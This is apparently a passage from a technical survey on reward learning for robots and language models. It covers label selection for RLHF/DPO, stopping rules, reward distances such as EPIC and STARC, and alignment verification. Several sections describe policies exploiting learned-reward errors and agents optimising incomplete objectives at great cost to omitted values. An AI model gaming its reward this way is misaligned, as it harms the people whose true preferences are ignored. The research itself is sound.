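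High variance does not make up for inaccuracy in a reward model. If training on a learned reward goes on long enough, the true reward stops rising and may fall, because the language model starts to exploit the learned reward's errors. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the language model, since answers that are likely for one language model may be rare for another.

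Multiplying the rewards by a constant does not help either, because it enlarges the noise in the steps as much as the steps themselves. In preliminary tests, it did not change the results. Normalising within a group enlarges a gap of 0.01 to the same size as a gap of 1, but if the reward model's scores are off by 0.05, it is enlarging an error.

A reward model has to rank correctly the answers that the language model will produce during training, and the gaps between their scores have to be large enough to learn from. A general benchmark tests neither directly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted which reward model would train the better policy much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark results, but one kept improving the language model it trained, while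 the other made the same model's performance collapse as the measured reward rose.

### Choosing comparisons for the sake of the policy

If accuracy is not the goal, a developer with a limited budget for labels (answers to comparison questions) should not choose the comparisons that improve accuracy most. Writing more answers is cheap, while having people compare them is expensive. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore propose generating a large pool of answers for each prompt and sending only selected pairs to the annotators. They look for the sampling plan $D$ that maximises

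$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat\pi_n(D))\big],$$

where $\hat\pi_n(D)$ is the policy that DPO produces from $n$ labels on pairs drawn according to $D$. The measure of success is the penalised objective $J$ under the true reward, so the plan gets no credit for accuracy that does not improve the policy.

Their analysis first removes the directions that shift all answers to a prompt equally, which no comparison can identify. It then sums what the planned comparisons reveal about the remaining parameters in a single information matrix. Matching upper and lower bounds show that this matrix governs how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The resulting criterion favours comparisons that reduce the uncertainty that harms the policy most. On artificial problems, film reviews and a public collection of dialogues, the plans reached the same quality with fewer labels than common selection rules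 needed. The developer has to fix the whole plan before seeing any label, which suits batches of human annotation but means that later comparisons can't be adapted to earlier labels.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, choose pairs in rounds and base the choice on the language model that they are training. They argue that better data for a separate reward model may not lead to a better policy, because a further training step comes in between. Their rule picks the pair that maximises

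$$\big\|\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, the gradients show how each answer's reward depends on the model's weights, and $V$ summarises the pairs chosen so far. A pair scores highly if its label would teach the model something that earlier labels did not.

In each round, the rule chose 50 of 3,000 pairs. Across three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering long questions, the method generally earned higher rewards than random choice and two rival rules. One rival did worse than random on one of the models. Lin and colleagues also trained two versions of the same model on three sets of comparisons, and the set that was best for one version was worst for the other. The rule measures only uncertainty about reward differences, not whether resolving that uncertainty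 would change the final policy's answers.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes. Thirty language models answered each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the answers, and another language model judged them. On each resulting data set, they trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. They treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

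| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One that may be the best, one that may be the worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer against a small one's, without a judge (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

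Choosing uncertain pairs to label produced a reward model about as good as choosing random pairs did, but improved the policy only a third as much. DeltaQwen produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. With DRTS and DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs, but the reward model needed about 40,000 labels to match one trained on the full data set.

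These results fit poorly with the theory of informative questions, since a label that the learner can predict carries little information. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps between answers give a cleaner training signal than close comparisons between two strong answers. DeltaQwen goes further by labelling the large model's answer as better without checking. Much of the benefit for the policy must then come from having a good answer to imitate and a bad one to avoid, rather than from learning anything new about preferences. However, DeltaQwen did much worse with two other training algorithms.

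*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest saving in labels. Its method updates a reward model and a language model with 9 billion parameters after every 64 prompts, and uses a model of the reward's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the language model did as well as one trained with standard RLHF on 200,000. The researchers extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million labels. The method also collects fresh answers throughout and changes the training rule to prevent a late collapse, so even the tenfold saving is not due to the choice of comparisons alone. The researchers could not get comparable results without a reward model.

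Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, report the opposite result. Their selection rule picked the prompts on which the language model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Across models with up to 7 billion parameters, it gave little or no advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It helped mainly by preventing severe failures. When one small model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points on average, with wide variation between runs, but its accuracy stayed level when the selection rule chose the pairs.

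The source of the answers may explain part of the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues could pair answers from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues drew all answers from the model in training, so even the largest gap between two answers may have been modest. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule, and they leave open whether much larger models would behave the same way. In all four of these experimental studies, other models supplied the labels during training, so the savings are in simulated judgments. People may find some of the selected pairs harder to judge than others.

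### Where exact computation ends

In one respect language models are easier than the robots of earlier sections. Answering a prompt is a single decision, so there is no route to plan. The difference in return between two policies on a prompt is

$$\sum_y \big[\pi_1(y \mid x) - \pi_2(y \mid x)\big]\, r(x,y),$$

the familiar product with answer probabilities in place of visit frequencies. For a fixed list of 16 answers, the formula for $\pi^*$ even gives the best penalised policy under any sampled reward without training. A developer could then choose comparisons by the method of Lindner and colleagues.

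Extending the calculation from a list of 16 answers to the full language model is difficult. The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer, and the answers that matter most may be ones the model has not yet learned to write. An ensemble of small networks replaces the Gaussian process, so uncertainty is estimated from the networks' disagreement instead of computed exactly. A label on one prompt also changes weights that affect the answers to all other prompts. Ellis and colleagues avoided this in their Reddit experiment by describing each comment with a fixed list of features. Lin and colleagues have to approximate the effect by computing gradients for a small add-on to the network, compressing them to 8,192 numbers and updating the model only once per batch.

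The theory of Han and colleagues is closest to the exact methods because it traces each label's effect on the policy's loss. But it assumes that the network can represent the best policy, and it defines how informative a comparison is using the true parameters, which nobody knows when choosing the pairs. The other methods report win rates or benchmark scores. Regan and Boutilier's robot could stop asking questions once its worst-case regret was low enough, but developers have no comparable number for a language model.

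## Deciding when enough is known and testing it

A robot that can compute its worst-case regret has a clear point at which to stop asking questions. Regan and Boutilier let it stop once minimax regret falls to a level the designer accepts. Designers who cannot compute minimax regret, or who find it too cautious, use other stopping rules.

| Stop when | What this guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
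| worst-case regret is below a limit | regret below the limit under every feasible reward | the true reward is feasible, and the calculation covers every policy |
| regret is probably below a limit | regret below the limit with a stated probability | the learner's beliefs are well founded |
| the candidate policies agree | zero regret | the candidates include the best policy for every plausible reward |
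| the best question costs more than it is worth | no single question is worth asking | "worth" refers to the decision, and no questions are useful only together |
| the budget runs out | a known cost | nothing, but it limits no regret |

The regret guarantees also depend on the model of the person's behaviour. Skalse points out in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that nobody should expect this model to be exactly right.

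### What each stopping rule can miss

One far-fetched reward can keep the worst-case regret high even after many questions. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let a robot stop when it is, say, 95 per cent confident that its regret is below a limit. They measure regret as a share of what the best policy gains over random actions:

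$$\frac{G(\pi^*) - G(\pi)}{G(\pi^*) - G(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

The robot samples reward functions from its beliefs, computes its policy's regret under each, and sorts the results. With 100 samples, it uses the 99th-smallest regret as its estimate of the 95 per cent limit, because the 95th-smallest may be too low by chance. The 99th is high enough about 96 per cent of the time. In small grid worlds, the estimated limits came close to zero after five or six simulated demonstrations, and the true regret rarely exceeded them.

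Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose demonstrations so as to reach such a guarantee quickly. They check whether the policy's choice in each state loses less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, because losses of that size at every step add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \epsilon(1-\gamma) = \epsilon.$$

The learner asks for a demonstration from whichever starting state it expects to reveal the most about which choices exceed this limit. The method requires known dynamics and a known level of noise in the expert's choices. Both methods compute the stated probability from the learner's own beliefs, so it is unreliable if the learner initially gave the true reward almost no probability.

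Checking whether candidate policies agree is simpler but easier to pass by luck. Suppose there is a 5 per cent probability that some other policy is best. Ten sampled rewards will all lead to the same policy 60 per cent of the time, and the learner needs 59 samples to bring that figure below 5 per cent. Trinh and colleagues compare their method with a related rule, which stops when the policy has not changed over several demonstrations. The policy can stay the same just because the person has demonstrated the same thing several times. Agreement can also be too strict a requirement when two policies are almost equally good.

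Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, subtract a cost from each question's information gain. They prove that a robot maximising information gain should stop exactly when every question's cost exceeds its gain. But their information gain covers the whole reward. In the food world, rating the cherry gives 0.80 nats, so under their rule that question would still be worth asking at a cost of 0.5 nats. Using the value of information instead avoids this waste, but the robot may then stop too early if two questions are useful only together. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, tested the original rule on simulated users in four environments and found that it stopped at a nearly optimal point. They defined the optimum as the point where total information minus total cost is highest, so the result does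 not show how well the robots would have behaved.

With a fixed budget, how much the learner finds out depends on which demonstrations it requests. Bajgar and colleagues describe an earlier method that requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In their grid world, this method can use the whole budget on a "jail" that the agent cannot leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert chooses at random, and more demonstrations don't make her next action easier to predict.

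### A computed regret of zero

Suppose the first house has a third route, to the cherry and the pear, but the robot has left it out of its candidate policies. Perhaps someone opened a door after the robot made its map, or the training run that should have found the route failed.

| Route | Collects | True return | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cherry and apple | 1.3 | yes |
| 2 | cherry and corn | 1.1 | yes |
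| 3 | cherry and pear | 2.1 | no |

The robot asks whether the apple is worth more than the corn, is told that it is, and takes route 1. Route 2 is the only alternative it considers, so it computes a regret of zero. If its model of the person's answers allows for a little noise, the computed regret is close to zero and shrinks each time the robot repeats the question. The true regret is 2.1 − 1.3 = 0.8, four times what the robot would have lost by ranking the corn above the apple.

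More targeted questions will not reveal the mistake, because neither candidate route passes the pear. A learner trying to reduce uncertainty about the whole reward would eventually have asked about the pear and learned that this person loves pears. Its wasteful questions give it some protection against errors in the list of candidates, though it would still have to look for a route that passes the pear.

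A robot with the right map can avoid the mistake by comparing its policy with every possible policy instead of just those on a short list. If it knows that the apple is worth 0.7 and the pear is worth between 0 and 2, the worst-case regret of route 1 is 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, so it keeps asking. But if the map lacks the door, the robot can't find the third route by any calculation based on the map.

### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence

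Developers commonly test a learned reward on comparisons that they kept out of the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper by Fluri and colleagues in Skalse's research agenda, is subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Low error on held-out comparisons from the same source does not guarantee low regret either, as a short calculation shows.

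Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of a learned reward $\hat r$ on the test data. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under $\hat r$ and $\pi^*$ the best under the true reward. Suppose that neither policy spends a share of its time on any state-action pair that is more than $K$ times the pair's share of the test data. The learned reward then misjudges the return of each policy by at most $K\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, it makes $\hat\pi$ look too good by that amount and $\pi^*$ too bad by the same amount, so

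$$G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2K\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A low test error therefore guarantees low regret if $K$ is small. But planning tends to make $K$ large, because a planner searches for the behaviour with the highest learned return and so tends to find places where the learned reward is too high.

For example, suppose the learned reward is wrong in only one state, where it gives 10 and the true reward is 0. If that state makes up one in 10,000 test samples, the average error is only 0.001. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that stays in that state has a return of 100 under the learned reward but 0 under the true reward. If the best policy gets a true reward of 1 per step, its return is 10, so choosing the policy that stays in the state gives a regret of 10.

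For fixed test data that cover every state and action, the regret falls to zero as the error does. But for any error above zero, some test sets that cover every state and action still permit a large regret because they include too little data from the crucial state. Accuracy on comparisons is even weaker evidence because it ignores the size of the differences, which determined the best choice in the coin-toss example.

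For language models, the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits $K$. If the test answers come from the reference model and the rewards for each prompt span a range of at most $R$, the trained model can make no answer more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. With $R = 1$, this limit is about 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, so a weak penalty provides almost no guarantee.

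Training a policy on the learned reward and watching what it does is a more direct test, but it covers only one environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A is out of reach after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. The test can also reject a good reward if the training algorithm fails to find its optimal policy.

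### Evaluation measures that disagree

In simulations, the researcher knows the true reward and can measure the error directly. Robotics researchers commonly compare the learned weights with the true ones or compute how much true reward the robot collects. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show that each measure can mislead. In their example, a robot drives to a goal for a user who gives a short path and a smooth path equal weights of 0.5.

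| Learned weights | Similarity to true weights | Regret on first trip | Regret on second trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The two estimates are equally close to the truth, but on the first trip one gives the user a result more than six times as bad as the other. On the second trip, to a different goal, the other estimate does worse. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that neither similar weights nor good results in training give a useful worst-case guarantee. Unless the estimated weights are identical to the true ones, they can lead to an unlimited loss however similar they are, and good results in a training task guarantee no minimum share of the possible reward in a test task.

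They also compared random pairs of true and estimated weights in three tasks: navigation near people, driving, and a robot arm that serves drinks. The correlation between weight similarity and the reward collected averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between reward in training and in testing averaged 0.80 for serving drinks but 0.44 for navigation and 0.48 for driving. Wilde and colleagues found a much stronger correlation between driving situations, but theirs came from learned estimates rather than random draws. A good score in one task can therefore be reassuring for some learners and tasks, but designers have to check whether that holds for their own.

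### EPIC, DARD and STARC

A better distance between two rewards would ignore the differences that cannot affect behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, which Ellis and colleagues use to choose queries, for this purpose. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random states and actions. If someone raises the potential of $s$ by 1, the first term falls by 1 and the term $-r(s,A,S')$ rises by 1, so the change cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Using a correlation also removes the effect of positive scaling.

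Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of planning with one reward when the other is true is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|r\|}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\|r\|$ is the size of the true reward and $K$ again measures how thinly the chosen transitions cover what the two optimal policies do. The bound applies in any environment with the same states and actions, as long as the coverage is adequate. But it is very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as high as 40,000, and the factor in front of the size and the distance is then 6.4 million.

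To show how much coverage matters, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal itself. On random movements, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than the 0.036 for a reward learned from ratings. On an expert's movements, Mirage's distance was 0.00005. But a policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for one trained on the reward learned from ratings. The problem showed up only on a mixture of random and expert movements, where Mirage's distance was 0.397, because these movements often went around the wall and then away from the goal.

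EPIC's averages also include impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Training data contain no such transitions, so a learned reward gives them arbitrary values. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues therefore propose DARD in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). DARD draws the next states from a model of the environment. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, it was better than EPIC at predicting how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform. DARD suits environments whose dynamics will hardly change between learning and deployment.

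Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore successor-state redistribution. One version replaces each reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return of some fixed policy $\pi$ from state $s$. It then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

| Distance | Differences it ignores | Depends on the dynamics? | Proven link to regret |
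|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | shaping, positive scaling | no | upper bound for optimal policies |
| DARD | shaping, positive scaling | yes | none |
| STARC | shaping, positive scaling, redistribution | yes | upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret |

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. STARC's bounds cover any change of policy that raises the return under the learned reward, and they express the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns. This matters when that gap is small. If the robot can only choose between routes 1 and 2, confusing the apple with the corn loses 0.2 in return, which is the whole gap. EPIC's bound instead scales with the size of the whole reward, including parts that no policy can change. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no bound on the relative loss, and that the EPIC distance can be above zero for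 rewards that rank all policies alike in every environment.

In a test with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.78 for DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Results were less precise in a continuous robot-arm task. Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, which should have been 0, and 1.71 between opposite ones. The estimates were in the right order, but a designer could not have used them to check whether a distance was below a fixed limit.

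For a robot that always finds the best route, STARC is stricter than necessary because it also counts disagreements about bad routes. A robot with several houses needs a separate STARC calculation for each. More importantly, all three distances require a second reward for comparison, and people learn rewards when they cannot write down the true one, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell note in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group of similar ones, but methods that share training data can also share its gaps. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares a reward's ranking of distributions over trajectories with a person's ranking, so it does not require a numerical true reward.

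### A driving test for an agent's values

Sometimes the designer needs only a yes or no: does this robot want what its user wants? Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, which should be short and work for any candidate. They call a robot aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. They assume that the robot acts optimally for its own reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. A sufficient condition is then that the robot's weights $w'$ satisfy

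$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ that is optimal for the human and every action $b$ that is not. Here $\Phi(s,a)$ counts, with discounting, the features that the human's best policy collects after taking $a$ in $s$. A robot that values everything equally fails, because the inequality is strict.

Most of these conditions follow from others, so the test can be short. For the three houses, two questions are enough, because a robot that prefers the pear to the apple and the apple to the corn must also prefer the pear to the corn. In a grid world with an island, Brown and colleagues likewise needed only two comparisons, one between reaching the goal and wandering, and one between land and water.

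If people can't state their reward in numbers, a program has to infer it from their preferences before it can build the test. In a driving simulator with simulated people, one such test needed six questions and classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72 per cent accurate. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must know the reward, build two special environments and see the robot's whole policy in both.

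A test is less reliable if it can only check what the robot does in chosen states, since the robot might act differently the next time. The test also misses anything its designer overlooked. If the designer forgot the third route in the first house, the only question would be about the apple and the corn, and a robot that dislikes pears would pass.

### Signs of failure and how to check for them

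| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| missing candidate policies | the person gives a high value to something no candidate reaches | set unexplored rewards to their highest plausible values and plan again from scratch |
| wrong list of tasks | plausible rewards lead to different policies in a new environment | hold out some environments, including ones chosen to be difficult |
| overconfident belief | answers contradict the learner's predictions too often | mix random questions with the targeted ones |
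| reward reused for another purpose | results depend on differences the data never determined | evaluate the new use directly, and retrain any policy from scratch |

Random questions test the learner's confidence only if it records a prediction before each answer. If it gives each prediction a 95 per cent chance of being right, it should get four or more of 20 wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. If it does get that many wrong, the designer should doubt the model of the person or the features rather than just collect more answers of the same kind. But random questions are a poor way to find rare problems. If only one question in a hundred would expose an error, the learner must ask 299 random questions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

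Testing in held-out environments can show which learned rewards transfer. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze so a policy trained in the old maze would run into it. New policies trained on rewards learned from ratings or comparisons had returns of −6.3 and −5.0, about as good as the −6.6 for policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained on rewards from two versions of an adversarial imitation method had returns of −22.7 and −29.0. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing test cases adversarially, which may also bound the error in untested cases.

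The adversarial method also shows why a reward needs a new test when its use changes. The method trains a policy and a reward together, and in the original maze those policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, almost the same as a policy trained on the true reward. When Gleave and colleagues used the finished rewards to train new policies from scratch in the same maze, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable for the movements that the original policies made, but not for those that an untrained policy tries. McKinney, Duan and colleagues call this a relearning failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, and criticise earlier work for judging learned rewards mainly by the agents trained alongside them.

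## Agents with open-ended tasks: is any part of the reward irrelevant?

The methods described so far all start from some limit on the tasks, such as one house, a list of mazes or a collection of prompts. Lazzati and Metelli consider this normal, and write that people almost always know in advance what they will use a learned reward for. But a purpose is less specific than a set of tasks. In their framework, planning with a learned reward requires stated dynamics. Someone who buys a robot to help around the house knows its purpose, but not which doors will be open next year or what the neighbours will ask it to fetch.

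When nobody knows yet how the reward will be used, Lazzati and Metelli suggest learning the full reward and measuring the loss by the distance from the true reward. If no entry of the learned reward is off by more than 0.01, the earlier bound for test errors applies without the factor $K$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the regret is at most 0.2 in any environment with the same states and actions. But the learner then has to ask about the cherry and the pear as carefully as about the apple, and learning only the decision-relevant part was meant to avoid those questions.

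The objection to learning only that part goes like this:

1. A fact about the reward is irrelevant only relative to a set of tasks.
2. Nobody can list the tasks of a general-purpose agent in advance.
3. For nearly every fact about the reward, there is some possible task in which it changes the best choice.
4. So nobody can safely set aside any part of the reward in advance.

The test that Skalse and colleagues propose makes irrelevance relative to tasks, since a use has to be named before anyone can check what it tolerates. Skalse also comes close to stating the premise about unlisted tasks. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he expects that people will at some point have to give an AI system a reward function to optimise in a "large and open-ended domain", because alternatives such as imitation are limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program trained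 on human games might play slightly better than any human by combining the best moves of many players, but it needs something to maximise in order to invent new strategies.

Skalse concludes that we need to know which reward-learning methods are reliable, not that every part of the reward matters. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, comes closer to the second claim in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. He doubts that "anything short of the maximally ambitious approach" can solve the problem people ultimately care about. That approach means learning someone's preferences about the very long term. Neither of them argues that every fact about the reward is relevant because some possible task depends on it, so that argument has to be judged separately.

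### How relevance grows with the tasks

The four foods are enough to test it. Their true values are 0.5 for the corn, 0.6 for the cherry, 0.7 for the apple and 1.5 for the pear. To choose between the apple and the corn, the robot only needs to know which has the higher value.

Four values have three independent differences, and three choices can involve all of them if each choice shares a food with the next: cherry or corn, apple or cherry, pear or apple. The first food in each pair is the better one, so the three answers rank the foods from best to worst as pear, apple, cherry, corn. This ranking also settles the three pairs that the robot hasn't faced. The sizes of the differences still don't matter.

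They start to matter when the robot can gamble. Suppose it can take the apple for sure, or search a garden where it finds the pear with probability $q$ and otherwise comes back with the corn. The garden is worth $0.5 + q$ on average, so the robot should search it if $q$ is above

$$\frac{r(\text{apple}) - r(\text{corn})}{r(\text{pear}) - r(\text{corn})} = \frac{0.2}{1.0} = 0.2.$$

The corresponding threshold for the cherry is 0.1. A robot that might face such gambles at any odds needs both ratios. Besides these ratios, the four values contain only a zero point and a unit. Adding a constant to all four values, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves both thresholds the same.

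The zero point matters once options differ in how many foods they include. One pear is worth 1.5 and two apples are worth 1.4 together, so the robot should bring the pear. If the learned value of each food is 1 too high, the robot computes 2.5 for the pear and 3.4 for the apples, and brings the apples. Knox and colleagues found the same problem in tasks that can end at different times. The unit is then the only part of the reward that could still be irrelevant, and the robot needs that too if it has to decide whether a food is worth its price.

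| Tasks the robot may face | What it needs to know | Still irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or corn | which is worth more | everything else |
| Any two single foods | the order of all four | the sizes of the gaps |
| Any gamble over single foods | the ratios of the gaps | the zero point and the unit |
| Any collection of foods, with or without gambles | the ratios of the values | the unit |
| Any collection of foods at a given price | the values | nothing |

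So the objection's third step is right about the foods. But the last three rows assume that the robot may face every possible gamble or price. If it faces fewer, it needs to know less about the reward. For example, if the garden only offers odds of 5, 15 or 25 per cent, the robot doesn't need to know that the apple's threshold is exactly 20 per cent, only that it lies between 15 and 25.

The table also marks a fact as relevant even when little depends on it. Suppose the robot values the other foods correctly but overestimates the apple by 0.05, so it sets the threshold at 25 per cent. At odds of 22 per cent it wrongly takes the apple, worth 0.70, when the garden is worth 0.72. In any single choice between gambles over one food at a time, the regret from this error is at most 0.05. As the task set grows, more facts become relevant in the yes-or-no sense, but the regret from a small error grows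 only if the stakes also grow.

Open-ended tasks are harder to handle when they involve things that were never on the list. If a shop starts to sell mangoes, the learner can't work out their value from those of the other four foods unless it assumes something about what makes a food good. Adding up values also assumes that an item's value doesn't depend on what the person already has, but someone with three apples may not want a fourth. If every combination can have its own value, four foods have 15 values to learn and 30 foods have more than a billion, which is too many for any learner to recover by asking. Learning everything first is therefore impractical, and the objection is better read as a warning that a designer who leaves something out is relying on an assumption about the tasks or the reward.

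### Objectives that omit something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to analyze how bad it can be to omit something from an objective. A state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits how much of them the world can contain at once. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the robot keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

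Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. The following numbers assume that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and that no attribute can fall below zero.

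| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective works well at first, because the system lacks revenue and engagement. Past the middle row, each further gain in the objective reduces diversity and well-being by more than the gain is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

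Their main theorem concerns omitted attributes that can fall far below zero. Under two conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes the objective includes or which algorithm the robot uses. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before reaching its minimum.

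An example with two attributes shows why the loss has no limit. Suppose an amount $s$ of either attribute is worth $1 - e^{-s}$ to a person, and the robot starts from zero of each and converts one into the other at a rate of one to one. After converting one unit, the person has gained 0.63 on the attribute in the robot's objective and lost 1.72 on the other. After five units, she has gained 0.99 and lost 147. Each further unit brings a smaller gain and a larger loss, but the robot keeps converting because its objective includes only the attribute that is increasing.

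This strongly supports the objection, with two qualifications. In the model, raising any attribute tightens the constraint, so the robot can always get more of what is in its objective by giving up something that isn't. The cherry in the first house involves no such trade-off, since both routes collect it. Omitting part of the reward is dangerous where the agent can exchange that part for something else. A more capable agent will presumably find more such exchanges, much as opening a door made the pear relevant.

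The robot in the model also assigns the omitted attributes zero value, rather than being uncertain about their value. A robot that is unsure of the pear's value can ask or hold back, but one whose objective omits the pear has no reason to. The theorem is an argument against fixed objectives that omit attributes, and it applies to an incomplete reward estimate only if the agent acts as though the estimate were complete.

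### Holding the rest still, or updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then look for solutions. If the robot can leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, any gain on the objective is a real gain. But to do this, the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

Alternatively, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. But a robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the objective before anybody can react, so in the worst case the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to improve the attributes in its objective.

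The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is how much utility a change in the attribute brings per unit of the shared resource it uses up:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is utility and $C$ measures how much of the resource the state uses. In the recommendation example this is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right pair. At the best point it is 0.1 for all four, and they should stop.

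The guarantee of improvement holds only near the current state, so how long it lasts depends on how fast the robot works. If revenue and engagement each rise by 1 a week, the designers have four weeks to change the objective. After six weeks, utility is back at its starting value of 16.

Combining the two remedies gives the best result. If the objective contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, the robot holds all the others constant, and the person keeps updating the pair, the world converges to the state that is best for her. The robot never needs more than two attributes at a time. This does not fully answer the objection, because somebody has to know which attributes are the most and least sensitive at every stage, and that takes knowledge of all of them. The robot can avoid learning the whole reward because it relies on a person who can recognise what has become scarce.

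### If the reward has few dimensions

Another answer is that any task may arise, but only a small part of the reward is relevant. If a person's taste in food depends only on sweetness and crunch, two weights determine every choice among foods, including the mango. Amin and colleagues rely on this assumption in their result on repeated inverse reinforcement learning, where the number of mistakes depends on the number of unknowns, not the number of tasks.

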